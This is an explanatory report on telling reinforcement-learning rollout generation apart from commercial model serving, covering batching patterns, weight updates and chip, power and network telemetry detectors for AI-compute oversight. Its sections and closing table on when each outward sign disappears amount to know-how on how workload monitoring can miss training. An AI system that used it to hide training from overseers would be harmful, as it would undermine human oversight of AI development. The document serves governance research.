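# Telling Reinforcement Learning Rollout Generation Apart from Ordinary Inference Serving

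## What is rollout generation, and who might need to recognise it?

Rollout generation is the part of reinforcement learning in which a language model attempts tasks so that a training program can score the attempts and adjust the model. Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to improve models at mathematics, programming and using software tools. Developers usually apply it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed body of data. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning has to produce much of its data during training, and it has to keep doing so because attempts from an old version of the model are less useful for training the new one.

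Generating rollouts takes a great deal of machine time, and from outside it resembles a more familiar job called serving, in which companies run finished models to answer users' requests. Both jobs use the same programs and the same kinds of chip. This makes it harder to tell whether a data centre is improving a model or only running one, and some rules and proposals for AI oversight depend on the answer.

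### One step of reinforcement learning

The model being trained is called the policy. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for making rollouts more efficient, describes its training as a loop. A controller draws a batch of B tasks, and the policy generates G attempts at each, giving B × G trajectories. A trajectory contains the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and produces), the results of any tool calls, and any records the later update needs, such as the probability the policy gave to each token. A checker or a second model scores every trajectory. The learner, the machine or cluster that does the training, uses the scores to update the policy's weights. It then sends the new weights to the machines that generate trajectories, and the loop starts again.

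In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 14 billion parameters on 32 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Each training step used 128 tasks with 8 attempts at each, for a total of 1,024 trajectories. Suppose the tasks are mathematics problems and a program gives each attempt 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the learner computes an "advantage" for each attempt by comparing it only with the other attempts at the same problem.

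A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r is the attempt's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the update makes the first kind of text more likely and the second kind less. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. The machines have then generated eight trajectories that contribute nothing to this comparison.

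The update has two parts. In the backward pass, the learner computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the training objective. In the optimiser update, it changes the weights accordingly. One batch of trajectories can supply several updates. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, then performed eight optimiser updates on the resulting 4,096 trajectories, using 512 for each.

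### What a rollout worker computes

A rollout worker is a machine that only generates trajectories. It first reads the whole task in parallel (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode), with another pass through the network for each token. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Recomputing the attention state of the earlier tokens every time would be very wasteful, so the machine keeps it in memory in the KV cache, named for the two sets of numbers it stores, "keys" and "values".

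The cache grows with the text. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from the AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that a request with a long chain of reasoning may begin with a few hundred megabytes of cache and end with tens of gigabytes. When memory runs short, the machine has to drop some requests' caches and later repeat the prefill for them. Decoding also requires reading the cache again for every new token. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bandwidth between the processor and its memory therefore limits decoding speed, leaving part of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. These constraints also arise outside training. *SortedRL* (2026) describes the same bandwidth limit in rollouts and in most systems that serve language models.

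A rollout worker performs prefill and decode and maintains a KV cache, exactly as a serving machine does. The backward pass and optimiser update, the two operations that would most clearly identify a job as training, happen on another machine. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the learner's GPUs held the gradients and the optimiser's running statistics for the weights in memory.

The overlap in software follows from the overlap in computation. Someone who has to generate thousands of long answers needs a program that packs many requests together and manages their caches, and developers of serving software have already written such programs. *Seer* and INTELLECT-2 both generate with vLLM, an open-source inference engine. *Bidirectional Resource Scheduling for Disaggregated and Asynchronous RL Post-Training* (2026) names vLLM and its rival SGLang as the typical rollout engines, while the learner commonly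 runs separate training software such as PyTorch FSDP or Megatron-LM. Finding vLLM on a machine therefore says next to nothing about which job the machine is doing. (The two jobs do differ in how the work arrives and what counts as doing it well, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Why generation can move away from the learner

Many systems use a colocated design, in which the same GPUs generate a batch, switch to training, and switch back. He et al. classify early versions of veRL and OpenRLHF, two common training frameworks, as colocated, and *Seer* also works this way. A machine in such a system runs a backward pass in every step, so it is not a rollout worker in the strict sense, and an observer has more evidence of what it is doing.

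Newer systems often separate generation from training. *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes a separate pool of GPUs for each, which lets the operator size the pools independently and mix different kinds of hardware. *ReFlow* (2026) adds that running the pools in parallel cuts the time GPUs sit idle while the last long answers finish.

Once the training and generation pools are separate, they can be in different buildings. Attempts at different tasks are independent, so generation workers have little reason to exchange data with each other. The training machines send them the policy's weights, and the workers send back finished trajectories. A distant worker keeps using old weights until the new ones arrive. The number of updates by which the generating policy is out of date is called the policy lag, and how much lag a training run tolerates determines how far apart the machines can be.

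INTELLECT-2 is the clearest demonstration that the arrangement works. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a trusted learner cluster and volunteers' machines around the world, which joined and left during the run. Sending each new 62-gigabyte version of the weights to these machines took 14 minutes on average, and they meanwhile generated rollouts with weights two or more steps old. Before the main run, the team had tested lags of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that its rewards rose just as they did without lag.

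Gao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both say that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training, in which every trajectory comes from the current policy, because stale data can reduce accuracy or stability. Both groups build synchronous systems, so their claim is unsurprising, but the INTELLECT-2 test was small and used answers of modest length, which makes it weak evidence against them for the largest models. For the present question, it is enough that scattered generation is possible and that at least one team has trained a fairly large model with it.

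### How much of the work is generation

Researchers have timed rollout generation in several settings. The figures below give its share of elapsed time in systems where training waits for generation to finish.

| Measured by | Setting | Share of step time spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model, 16 processors, answer lengths copied from production traffic | 49% |
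| Gholipour and colleagues | Same prompts, answers lengthened to imitate extended reasoning | 58% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter model, 32 GPUs, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 66–72% |
| Qin and colleagues | Three production-grade workloads | 63–87% |
| He and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter models, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) |
| He and colleagues | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or longer | Over 95% |

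The rollout share depends mostly on answer length. Longer answers mean more decoding and more waiting, because a batch finishes only when its slowest trajectory does. The share can shift within one training run: He and colleagues observed the average answer grow from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. The share also depends on hardware. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports a run in which 64 GPUs each hosted their own copy of a 14-billion-parameter model, spreading the load thinly, and notes that fewer copies, or a model too large for one GPU, would raise the rollout share. Slow scoring lowers it. In measurements by Gao and colleagues, programming tasks took the longest to score and had the lowest rollout share of the three kinds of task tested.

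These percentages may not be typical, because most come from teams presenting a method for speeding up rollouts, who have an incentive to choose workloads in which rollouts are the bottleneck. The lowest figures come from a survey that replayed ordinary production lengths. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of work done. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000. In a run that He and colleagues monitored, the first GPU to finish sat idle for roughly 76 per cent of the rollout phase. Even if a system spends 90 per cent of its time on rollouts, some of its GPUs may be idle for much of that time.

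When generation and training run at the same time, their shares of elapsed time overlap, so their shares of computation are a better guide. In INTELLECT-2, the distributed workers generating rollouts did about 4.5 times as much computation as the learner, or a little over 80 per cent of the total for those two jobs. An inspector who found only the learner would have missed most of the run's computation.

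### Three observers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a cloud provider that rents out machines normally has on record. The provider knows who the customer is, provided the customer has told the truth, and which hardware the customer rents for how many hours. It measures power consumption and traffic between machines, and it meters data entering or leaving the cluster. Some providers also collect more detailed readings, such as how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers do not ordinarily look at customers' code or data. In a scattered training run, the developer may rent machines for the rollout workers from one company and for the learner from another, so neither company's records cover the whole run.

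A network observer might be an internet carrier, or an agency that monitors the lines into a data centre. It can record which addresses communicate, when, in which direction and how much data they exchange, but encryption hides the content. It cannot see traffic that stays inside the building or anything that happens on the chips. But an observer at the right point in the network could notice that machines at several unrelated sites all exchange data with the same address, which a single provider might never find out.

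The third vantage point is a sensor on or near the chip, such as a meter on the power supply or the performance counters that chip makers build into their processors. These readings, taken without access to code or data, are called telemetry. In principle they can include the number of instructions executed, the rate at which data moves to and from memory, the traffic with neighbouring chips, and the power drawn. This is the closest view of the computation available without opening the customer's files, but it is also the narrowest, because the readings don't show who rented the machine or where the finished text goes.

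All three would be attempting workload classification, which means deciding from outside signs what kind of job a machine is running. Computer scientists had been sorting jobs on shared machines this way for years. Heim and colleagues described how it could be used to oversee frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and proposed categories based on the stages of a model's life: design, training (by which they mean pre-training), enhancement and deployment. They judged that providers could probably recognise pre-training and inference at large scale. They expected a big pre-training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with characteristic patterns of communication among the chips and little traffic to the outside.

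A scattered rollout worker has hardly any of those features. It also doesn't fit neatly into either of the categories that Heim and colleagues use, which place reinforcement learning under enhancement and inference under deployment, because it runs inference for the purpose of reinforcement learning. A classifier that correctly identified the computation as inference could therefore count most of a training run as deployment. Recognising inference more accurately would not help, because the machine is in fact running inference.

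A serving machine sends the text it generates to a user or a customer's program, while a rollout worker sends its text to a learner, which uses it to update the model that produced it. The question is which outward signs follow from this difference in purpose.

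## How does a rollout job behave differently from commercial serving?

A serving machine has to respond whenever a customer sends a request, whereas a rollout worker gets its tasks from a training program that controls when to send them. In their survey, Gholipour and colleagues derive five differences from this contrast: rollout tasks arrive in controlled batches, the time to finish the batch matters more than the wait for any one answer, the same tasks recur, the model keeps changing, and the output has to meet requirements specific to training. The survey presents these as reasons why engineers cannot reuse serving optimisations unchanged. It does not cover what an outsider could observe, so the outward signs have to be inferred from the engineering.

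### Batches that start together and wait for the slowest answer

At the start of a rollout phase, the training program has every task in the batch and can send them all out at once. Idle GPUs then go to full load together, at a time set by the training loop rather than by people's working hours. A sensor on the chip or a cloud provider that collects utilisation readings would detect the jump. A network observer would see much less, because the text of a mathematics problem is tiny compared with other traffic in a data centre.

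Customer traffic also has short peaks. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a day of requests to a Microsoft language-model service and found that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average rate. Within three five-minute windows, the busiest second reached 4.2, 1.6 and 1.7 times the window's average. A company that promises quick answers needs enough GPUs for such peaks, so many of them are underused between peaks. The researchers also replayed a day of production requests, with the original lengths and arrival times, to an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Average utilisation was 18.9 per cent for the processing cores and 14.3 per cent for memory. These figures illustrate the effect of provisioning for peaks, but they do not estimate how busy commercial clusters are, because they come from one small model and would have been higher with fewer GPUs.

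The second difference, the priority on finishing the batch, shows up at the end of the rollout phase. In a synchronous system, the learner waits for the last trajectory. When Gao et al. tested *RollPacker*, the longest answers were 25 to 32 times the median length. GPU utilisation began near 80 per cent, then fell quickly to zero on each GPU as it finished its answers, and stayed there until the batch was complete. He et al. found that more than 46 per cent of GPU capacity sat idle in veRL. An outside observer would see the workers start together, finish one after another, and then all wait while the learner updates the model.

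Commercial serving and rollout jobs both have a long tail of answer lengths, so the tail alone doesn't tell them apart. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) took the answer lengths for one of its test workloads directly from a record of ordinary requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the answer at the 99th percentile was 11 times as long as the median. A serving GPU that finishes a short answer can take the next customer's request, but a GPU in a synchronous rollout sits idle until the next batch.

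Average utilisation would hide this difference. If the GPU that He and colleagues found idle for 76 per cent of a rollout phase ran at 80 per cent for the rest of it, its average would be about 19 per cent, almost the same as in the replayed serving traffic. The two numbers come from different systems, so the match is a coincidence. In the TAILROLL tests, the rollout phase of one training step lasted between 30 seconds and nearly 11 minutes, depending on the tasks, so hourly averages would miss the cycle that readings every few seconds would show.

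Because no user is waiting, rollouts can also tolerate delays of several seconds. A developer can therefore pack the GPUs more tightly and use machines that the provider may take back at short notice. Commercial serving has stricter limits, and an operator keeps capacity in reserve to meet them. In the ROSE tests, for example, Gao and colleagues required the system serving the smaller model to deliver the first token within half a second and each later one within 150 milliseconds, for 99 per cent of requests. The survey describes a system called RLBoost that uses reclaimable machines only for rollouts, because losing one interrupts only the trajectories in progress there, while losing a training machine can interrupt an entire step. The provider would see the choice of machines in its rental records, but this is weak evidence because the same machines suit any work without a waiting user,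 including ordinary batch inference.

The start-stop pattern is likely to get fainter as the engineering improves, even if nobody is trying to hide it, because developers pay for GPUs that sit idle and are trying to eliminate the idle time, even in synchronous systems. RollPacker starts 25 per cent more tasks than it needs, with 25 per cent more attempts at each, and keeps those that finish first. It puts the slow tasks aside and later runs them together. In one test, four short steps and one long one replaced five ordinary steps. The longest answer in the short steps was up to 8.9 times shorter than before, and total training time fell by a factor of about 1.5. TLT, which the survey also covers, uses the idle time to train a small helper model that speeds up generation, so a chip sensor would record some gradient computation on a machine that mainly generates rollouts.

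### Repeated tasks, new weights and extra records

A training run often goes through the same set of tasks many times, typically 50 to 100 according to He and colleagues. In their production runs, the model usually makes 16 attempts at each task on each pass. The answers change slowly from one pass to the next. Between 75 and 95 per cent of the tokens in an answer could be reused from the previous pass, and when the researchers ranked tasks by answer length, only 2 to 4 per cent changed position significantly.

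This would be strong evidence for someone who could read the requests. Few customers send the same thousands of questions in bulk, week after week, although a company that regularly tests its models might. But hardly any observer can read the requests. A network observer sees at most the sizes of the messages, and not even those if the workers keep their own copy of the tasks. A company that sells access to a model and runs the inference engine itself is best placed to read them, because the requests pass through its own software.

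Repetition might also have a faint effect on the chip's performance counters. He et al. use old answers for speculative decoding, in which the engine guesses several tokens ahead and the policy checks all the guesses in one pass. A successful guess gives the processor more arithmetic to do each time it reads the cache from memory, and the counters could record that. But serving engines also use speculative decoding, with guesses from other sources, so the counters alone would not be enough to identify repetition as the cause.

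The fourth difference is that training keeps updating the policy, so new weights have to reach every worker. A network observer, a provider that meters traffic, or a sensor that records writes to memory may be able to detect the delivery. A KV cache is valid only for the weights that produced it, so systems that change the weights while answers are still in progress have to discard the caches and repeat the prefill for every unfinished answer. He and colleagues describe this as a considerable overhead. A chip sensor could in principle detect the burst of prefill immediately after the weights arrive. An ordinary serving machine does the same thing when its operator installs a new model version, but far less often. This is the hardest of the five differences to eliminate, because a worker that never receives new weights soon produces stale data.

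Training-specific correctness is the fifth. Many algorithms compare the probability of each token under the policy now being trained with its probability under the policy that generated it:

ρ = p(token | current policy) / p(token | generating policy)

The learner corrects for policy lag using the ratio of each token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. At zero lag the ratio should be 1, but the inference engine and the training software can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights because they round numbers or order the arithmetic differently. These errors affect the update. Rollout engines therefore commonly return a probability with every token, and developers try to keep the two calculations consistent.

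Someone who can read a rollout worker's output would notice the extra probabilities at once, but a network observer would see only additional encrypted bytes. The numerical format might give a chip sensor another clue, since a developer worried about consistency could avoid the low-precision arithmetic that makes generation cheaper. But Gholipour and colleagues list several systems that generate rollouts with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers and correct for the mismatch afterwards. The worker also doesn't have to send the probabilities, because the learner can calculate them later if it has the text and the right version of the weights.

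### The load depends on the kind of task

Rollouts for mathematics training typically have short questions and very long answers, but this profile fits other kinds of training badly. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (Hong, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes requests recorded at the AI company StepFun, where three kinds of rollout shared one group of inference machines. One kind had answers that a program could check, another took its training signal from human preferences, and the third was agentic, meaning that the model worked through a task over many turns and used tools between them.

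| Kind of rollout | Requests per session | Median input (tokens) | Median output (tokens) | 95th percentile of output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program-checked, single turn | 1 | 156 | 47,583 | 130,815 |
| Preference-based, single turn | 1 | 60 | 7,344 | 24,447 |
| Agentic, many turns | About 70 | 37,757 | 148 | 1,612 |

For program-checked tasks, the median output was about 300 times the median input, and at least one answer in twenty nearly reached the system's limit of 131,072 tokens. For agentic requests, the median input was about 250 times the median output, because every turn resends the whole history of the task to the model. Input also exceeded output in the ROSE measurements, making up 77 per cent of all tokens when Gao and colleagues trained models on a simple grid game and 86 per cent when they trained them on household tasks described in text.

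These differences affect how the hardware is used. Long answers keep a GPU in decode, while long inputs require prefill, which uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A classifier that recognises mathematics rollouts by their long decode phases would probably miss agentic rollouts. Those could easily be mistaken for traffic from a commercial coding assistant, which also sends a long history for each short action. Preference-based rollouts lie in between and resemble ordinary chat more than the other two do.

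Even one kind of task can load the hardware in different ways. If the engine keeps the history of an agentic session in its cache, it needs to process only the new part of each input. In a test with one of their two models, Hong and colleagues found that a well-tuned system reused cached text for 92.4 per cent of the input. When they let in too many sessions at once, the sessions pushed each other's cached text out of memory, reuse fell to 4.5 per cent, and the machines had to process nearly all the input again. Tools took up 6.6 per cent of the time in an agentic session with one model and 22.7 per cent with the other. Hong and colleagues say that their profiles are specific to their deployment and would change with the model, the data and the tools. Their system also runs all three kinds of task on the same machines, so a sensor there would record a mix of the three.

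### Generation without pauses

The start-stop cycle depends on the learner and the workers waiting for each other. Asynchronous systems reduce one or both waits. In the simplest version, workers generate the next batch with the existing weights while the learner is still training on the last one, so every trajectory is one update old when the learner uses it. Gholipour and colleagues call this the usual choice and cite LlamaRL, a system that ran this way with models of up to 405 billion parameters.

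AReaL and Laminar go further. AReaL always keeps tasks in progress. When new weights arrive, it interrupts unfinished answers, loads the weights and continues, so the beginning and end of one trajectory can come from different versions of the policy. Laminar delivers weights through intermediate machines, so each worker can collect them when it is ready, without waiting for slower workers. In systems like these, a new task replaces each finished one, as requests do on a busy serving machine, so tasks don't all start or stop together.

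Two teams disagree about how much idle time remains. Gao and colleagues write in the ROSE paper that AReaL eliminates it by generating continuously, but Gholipour and colleagues still found idle time in the TAILROLL tests, which used AReaL. While a batch was being collected, an inference engine had no request to work on 17 per cent of the time with no policy lag, 22 per cent with a lag of one update and 27 per cent with a lag of two. They attribute the increase to the system assigning requests to engines in rotation and never moving them, so that additional requests piled up on engines that were already slow. They tested one workload on four engines and were presenting a scheduler that moves requests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The dispute matters little to an observer, because the remaining idle time is scattered across machines at different moments, as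 it is in a serving cluster between peaks.

Developers can also avoid much of the pausing without introducing policy lag. According to the survey, RolloutPipe overlaps generation and training within a single step by passing finished groups of attempts to the learner as they come in, and it still trains only on trajectories from the current policy.

A start-stop cycle is good evidence of synchronous reinforcement learning, but its absence rules out only that design. It is unclear how many developers still use the synchronous design, because the largest companies publish few details of their systems. The survey reports that nobody has established how accuracy declines with lag for any family of tasks, although stable training has been reported for one method with trajectories up to 128 updates old. If that result holds for large models, the main reason to keep the synchronous design would be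 much weaker, and the start-stop cycle, which is the clearest outward sign of a rollout job, could become less common.

A steady load around the clock doesn't by itself distinguish a rollout job from commercial serving. Consumer traffic usually falls when people sleep, but a commercial service could have a steady load if its customers are mostly automated programs or if it has users in every time zone.

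### Rollouts on GPUs that serve customers

ROSE, a research system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Alibaba, uses the same GPU for serving and rollouts. The machines described so far each did only one of these jobs. ROSE combines them because serving clusters have spare capacity and rollouts need more compute at some times than at others. Some training algorithms keep generating until they have enough groups in which the attempts' scores differ. In one run, this raised the number of trajectories in a step to as much as 5.7 times the batch size the user had requested. Borrowing GPUs from the serving cluster for such steps is cheaper than buying enough to handle them.

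The operator installs the rollout model in advance on GPUs that serve a different model to customers. The rollout model occupies at most 2 gigabytes of GPU memory while inactive, and the system can activate it within five seconds. The two models then share the GPU's memory and processing time, and customers have priority for both.

The two models share a pool of memory, divided into small pages that either can use for its KV cache. ROSE reserves part of the memory, for example 20 per cent, for customer requests. If a burst of these requests starts to consume the reserve, ROSE halves the memory allowance for rollouts, cancels those that no longer fit and sends them to other GPUs. It does not raise the allowance again until the next training step, so memory does not move back and forth between the two models during a burst.

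For processing time, the models take turns. Before it lets the rollout model run, the system calculates how long each waiting customer request could still be delayed:

slack = (arrival time + permitted wait) − current time − predicted prefill time

Suppose a customer is promised a first token within 500 milliseconds, has already waited 100, and the prefill will take 250. The slack is 150 milliseconds, and rollout work can go first only if it fits in that time. ROSE uses the smallest slack among all waiting requests and makes a similar calculation for the gaps between tokens. It also cuts long rollout inputs into pieces of, say, 512 tokens so that no piece holds up a customer for long. If a rollout makes no progress for about two seconds, ROSE moves it elsewhere.

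Gao and colleagues tested ROSE on a training cluster of up to 48 GPUs and a separate serving cluster of 64, with replayed customer traffic. Compared with a system limited to its own fixed set of GPUs, ROSE processed on average 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens per second with a standard algorithm, and up to 3.3 times as many with an algorithm that needs a varying number of trajectories. Part of that gain came from the extra hardware it borrowed. ROSE completed rollouts 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as a system that rented extra interruptible machines. The trained models scored nearly the same as those trained without ROSE.

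Customer response times got worse but stayed within the limits. The table gives the delay that 99 per cent of requests stayed under, alongside the same figure for a serving system that ran no rollouts.

| Served model and measure | Without rollouts | ROSE, with rollouts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, first token | 315 ms | 338 ms | 500 ms |
| 7 billion parameters, each later token | 118 ms | 136 ms | 150 ms |
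| 32 billion parameters, first token | 716 ms | 838 ms | 1,000 ms |
| 32 billion parameters, each later token | 313 ms | 398 ms | 450 ms |

The comparison system used different serving software, so rollouts may not account for the whole difference. A customer who kept careful records might notice the slower answers but could not tell whether rollouts or more traffic from other customers caused them.

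If a GPU runs rollouts in the quiet moments between customer requests, an inspector would still find the commercial model, real customers and contracted response time that the company had declared. Telemetry would show higher and smoother utilisation, but any well-run serving cluster aims for that. The new weights still have to come in from the training cluster, so that transfer remains as a trace of the rollouts. Because the machine switches between the two jobs many times a minute, a rule that sorts machines by workload would need to account for each job's share, such as its fraction of tokens or processing time.

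ROSE is an experiment, and its results do not show that any company runs rollouts this way in production. But a company that owns both clusters has a clear incentive to do so, because it can make use of GPUs it has already paid for. Gao and colleagues report that the two models they installed cover 59 per cent of the agentic training jobs in their own cluster.

### Customer requests that are also training data

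Rollout generation and commercial serving can share a GPU while handling separate requests, but a single request can also serve both purposes. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used live users' requests to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day at the time, and users in effect scored its suggestions by accepting or ignoring them.

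Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. Training on this reward teaches the model to keep quiet when it is less confident than that. Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

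Like other reinforcement learning, the method requires fresh data, so after each update Cursor released the new model to users and collected data again. Jain said it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next training step.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the result for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release an improved version several times a day. Versions that fail the tests don't go out, so five hours is the shortest time between releases, not the average. Both posts are Cursor's own accounts of its product, and neither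 offers outside verification.

Of the five differences, only the changing model still applies to Cursor's requests. Users decide when to send requests and wait for the responses, so response time matters as much as in any other service. The tasks come from users' actual projects rather than a fixed set that recurs, and no batch has to finish before the next request can start. Jain describes calculating token probabilities afterwards in ordinary training software, so the serving machine doesn't need to record them. The model changes every few hours, whereas a conventional rollout worker might receive new weights every few minutes.

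Updating a model every few hours is still quick by the standards of normal serving. Jain called the practice unusual in 2025 and wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months. Frequent replacement of a production model could have been a useful sign at the time. It becomes less useful if more companies adopt the method or often update production models for other reasons, such as fixing faults.

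The definition of serving used for oversight is also hard to apply here, because it assumes a finished model, and Composer is in commercial use and in training at once. The computation does not have to change when a company starts to learn from its customers' requests. The company could generate an answer today, keep the record, and decide tomorrow whether to train on it, as long as the data had not gone stale. A sensor on the serving machine could not detect that decision because it would be made after the answer was generated.

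### When each sign disappears

| Outward sign | Cause | Who could see it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many GPUs go from idle to full load at the same moment | The training program releases a whole batch at once | Chip sensor; cloud provider with utilisation readings | Tasks flow continuously, as in asynchronous systems, or come from live users |
| GPUs fall idle one by one, then all wait | The learner needs the slowest trajectory before it can update | Chip sensor; cloud provider with readings every few seconds | Generation and training overlap, other work fills the gaps, or the readings are long averages |
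| High load with little reserve, or use of interruptible machines | No user is waiting for the answer | Chip sensor for the load; cloud provider for the rental records | Rollouts share GPUs with customers, or each request is itself a customer's |
| The same tasks return many times | The run makes repeated passes over one dataset | Operator of an inference service that can read requests; at most, a network observer who sees repeated message sizes | Each task appears once, tasks come from live users, or nobody outside can read them |
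| Very long answers to short questions | Training on mathematics or similar reasoning tasks | Chip sensor, as long periods of decode | The tasks are agentic or preference-based, or several kinds share a machine |
| New weights arrive, sometimes followed by a burst of prefill | The policy changes after each update, which makes old caches invalid | Cloud provider; network observer if the weights cross an outside line; chip sensor | Updates become as rare as ordinary model releases, at the price of staler data |
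| A probability accompanies every token | The learner needs it to correct for policy lag | Anyone who can read the output; a network observer sees only extra bytes | The learner calculates the probabilities itself |

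## Can chip telemetry or power measurements tell the two apart?

Three studies from 2026 found that sensors on a chip, beside it or on a building's power supply can recognise AI training with high accuracy. The sensors detect the physical effects of calculating gradients, updating weights or synchronising many chips, none of which a rollout worker does. None of the three studies tested rollout generation, and no published study seems to have compared it directly with commercial serving, so any answer for rollouts has to be inferred from related measurements.

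### Physical signs of training

The most basic sign is extra arithmetic. A forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes about 4N, because it computes how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs of every layer.

training = forward pass + backward pass ≈ 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token

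The 32-billion-parameter model in INTELLECT-2 requires about 64 billion operations per token in inference and 192 billion in training. More operations switch more transistors, so training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on them.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a detector that draws partly on this difference. The detector uses nine readings available from NVIDIA GPUs through a standard monitoring interface, the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML): how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of incoming and outgoing data over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of the computer. Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the job and requires no access to code or data.

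The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second stretch of readings, they calculated 166 statistics, including average power, how much it varied, and whether the variation repeated at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else as training. Accuracy was almost as high with five-second stretches. When the researchers trained the classifier without one GPU model's data and tested it on that model, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent for each of the nine.

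The energy argument would not have been enough by itself, because it compares training and inference on the same number of tokens, and none of the nine counters measures tokens. Rahman and Tajdari also tested a shortcut based on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried on an H100 GPU, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, while decode remained distinct because memory speed limits it. The detector therefore needs patterns over time. In the two-step version that the researchers propose for practical use, the step that separates training from inference uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not the absolute levels of power and memory use.

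The optimiser update leaves a more specific sign, a dip in power. The update reads and rewrites large amounts of data in memory but does little arithmetic on it, so the processor draws less power than during the forward and backward passes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured this dip with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. The probe picks up the current's magnetic field, which they sampled 10 million times a second.

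The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, running inference or one of three kinds of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing training, the most common class, would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Most of the useful information was below 20 kHz, so the fast sampling was largely unnecessary. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent after the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

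For recordings in which the update takes up very little of the five seconds, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for the dip directly:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

The depth stays near zero during forward and backward passes, and is about 0.67 if the current falls to a third of its usual level. An idle moment can also cause a deep dip, so the rule requires most of the signal in the dip to be at low frequencies, which is typical of an optimiser update but not of an idle chip. The researchers ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update. An inspector taking five-second samples from a larger run, where updates can be much further apart, could not assume that each sample would contain one.

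The last sign appears only when many chips train together. Each chip calculates gradients for its share of the data, and then the chips exchange and combine the results before the next step. Power is high during the calculation and lower during the exchange. When thousands of chips do this in unison, the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the site's supply could detect this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. Training ran at 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, and power fell by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange. One large job made up 90 per cent of the AI load, and several smaller training jobs ran in the background. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference.

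Looking for a single sharp frequency works badly, because the pace of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. The detector therefore cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and searches for a strong frequency that moves only slowly from one piece to the next. It gives each possible path through the frequencies a score:

score = (sum of the log-strengths along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of pieces

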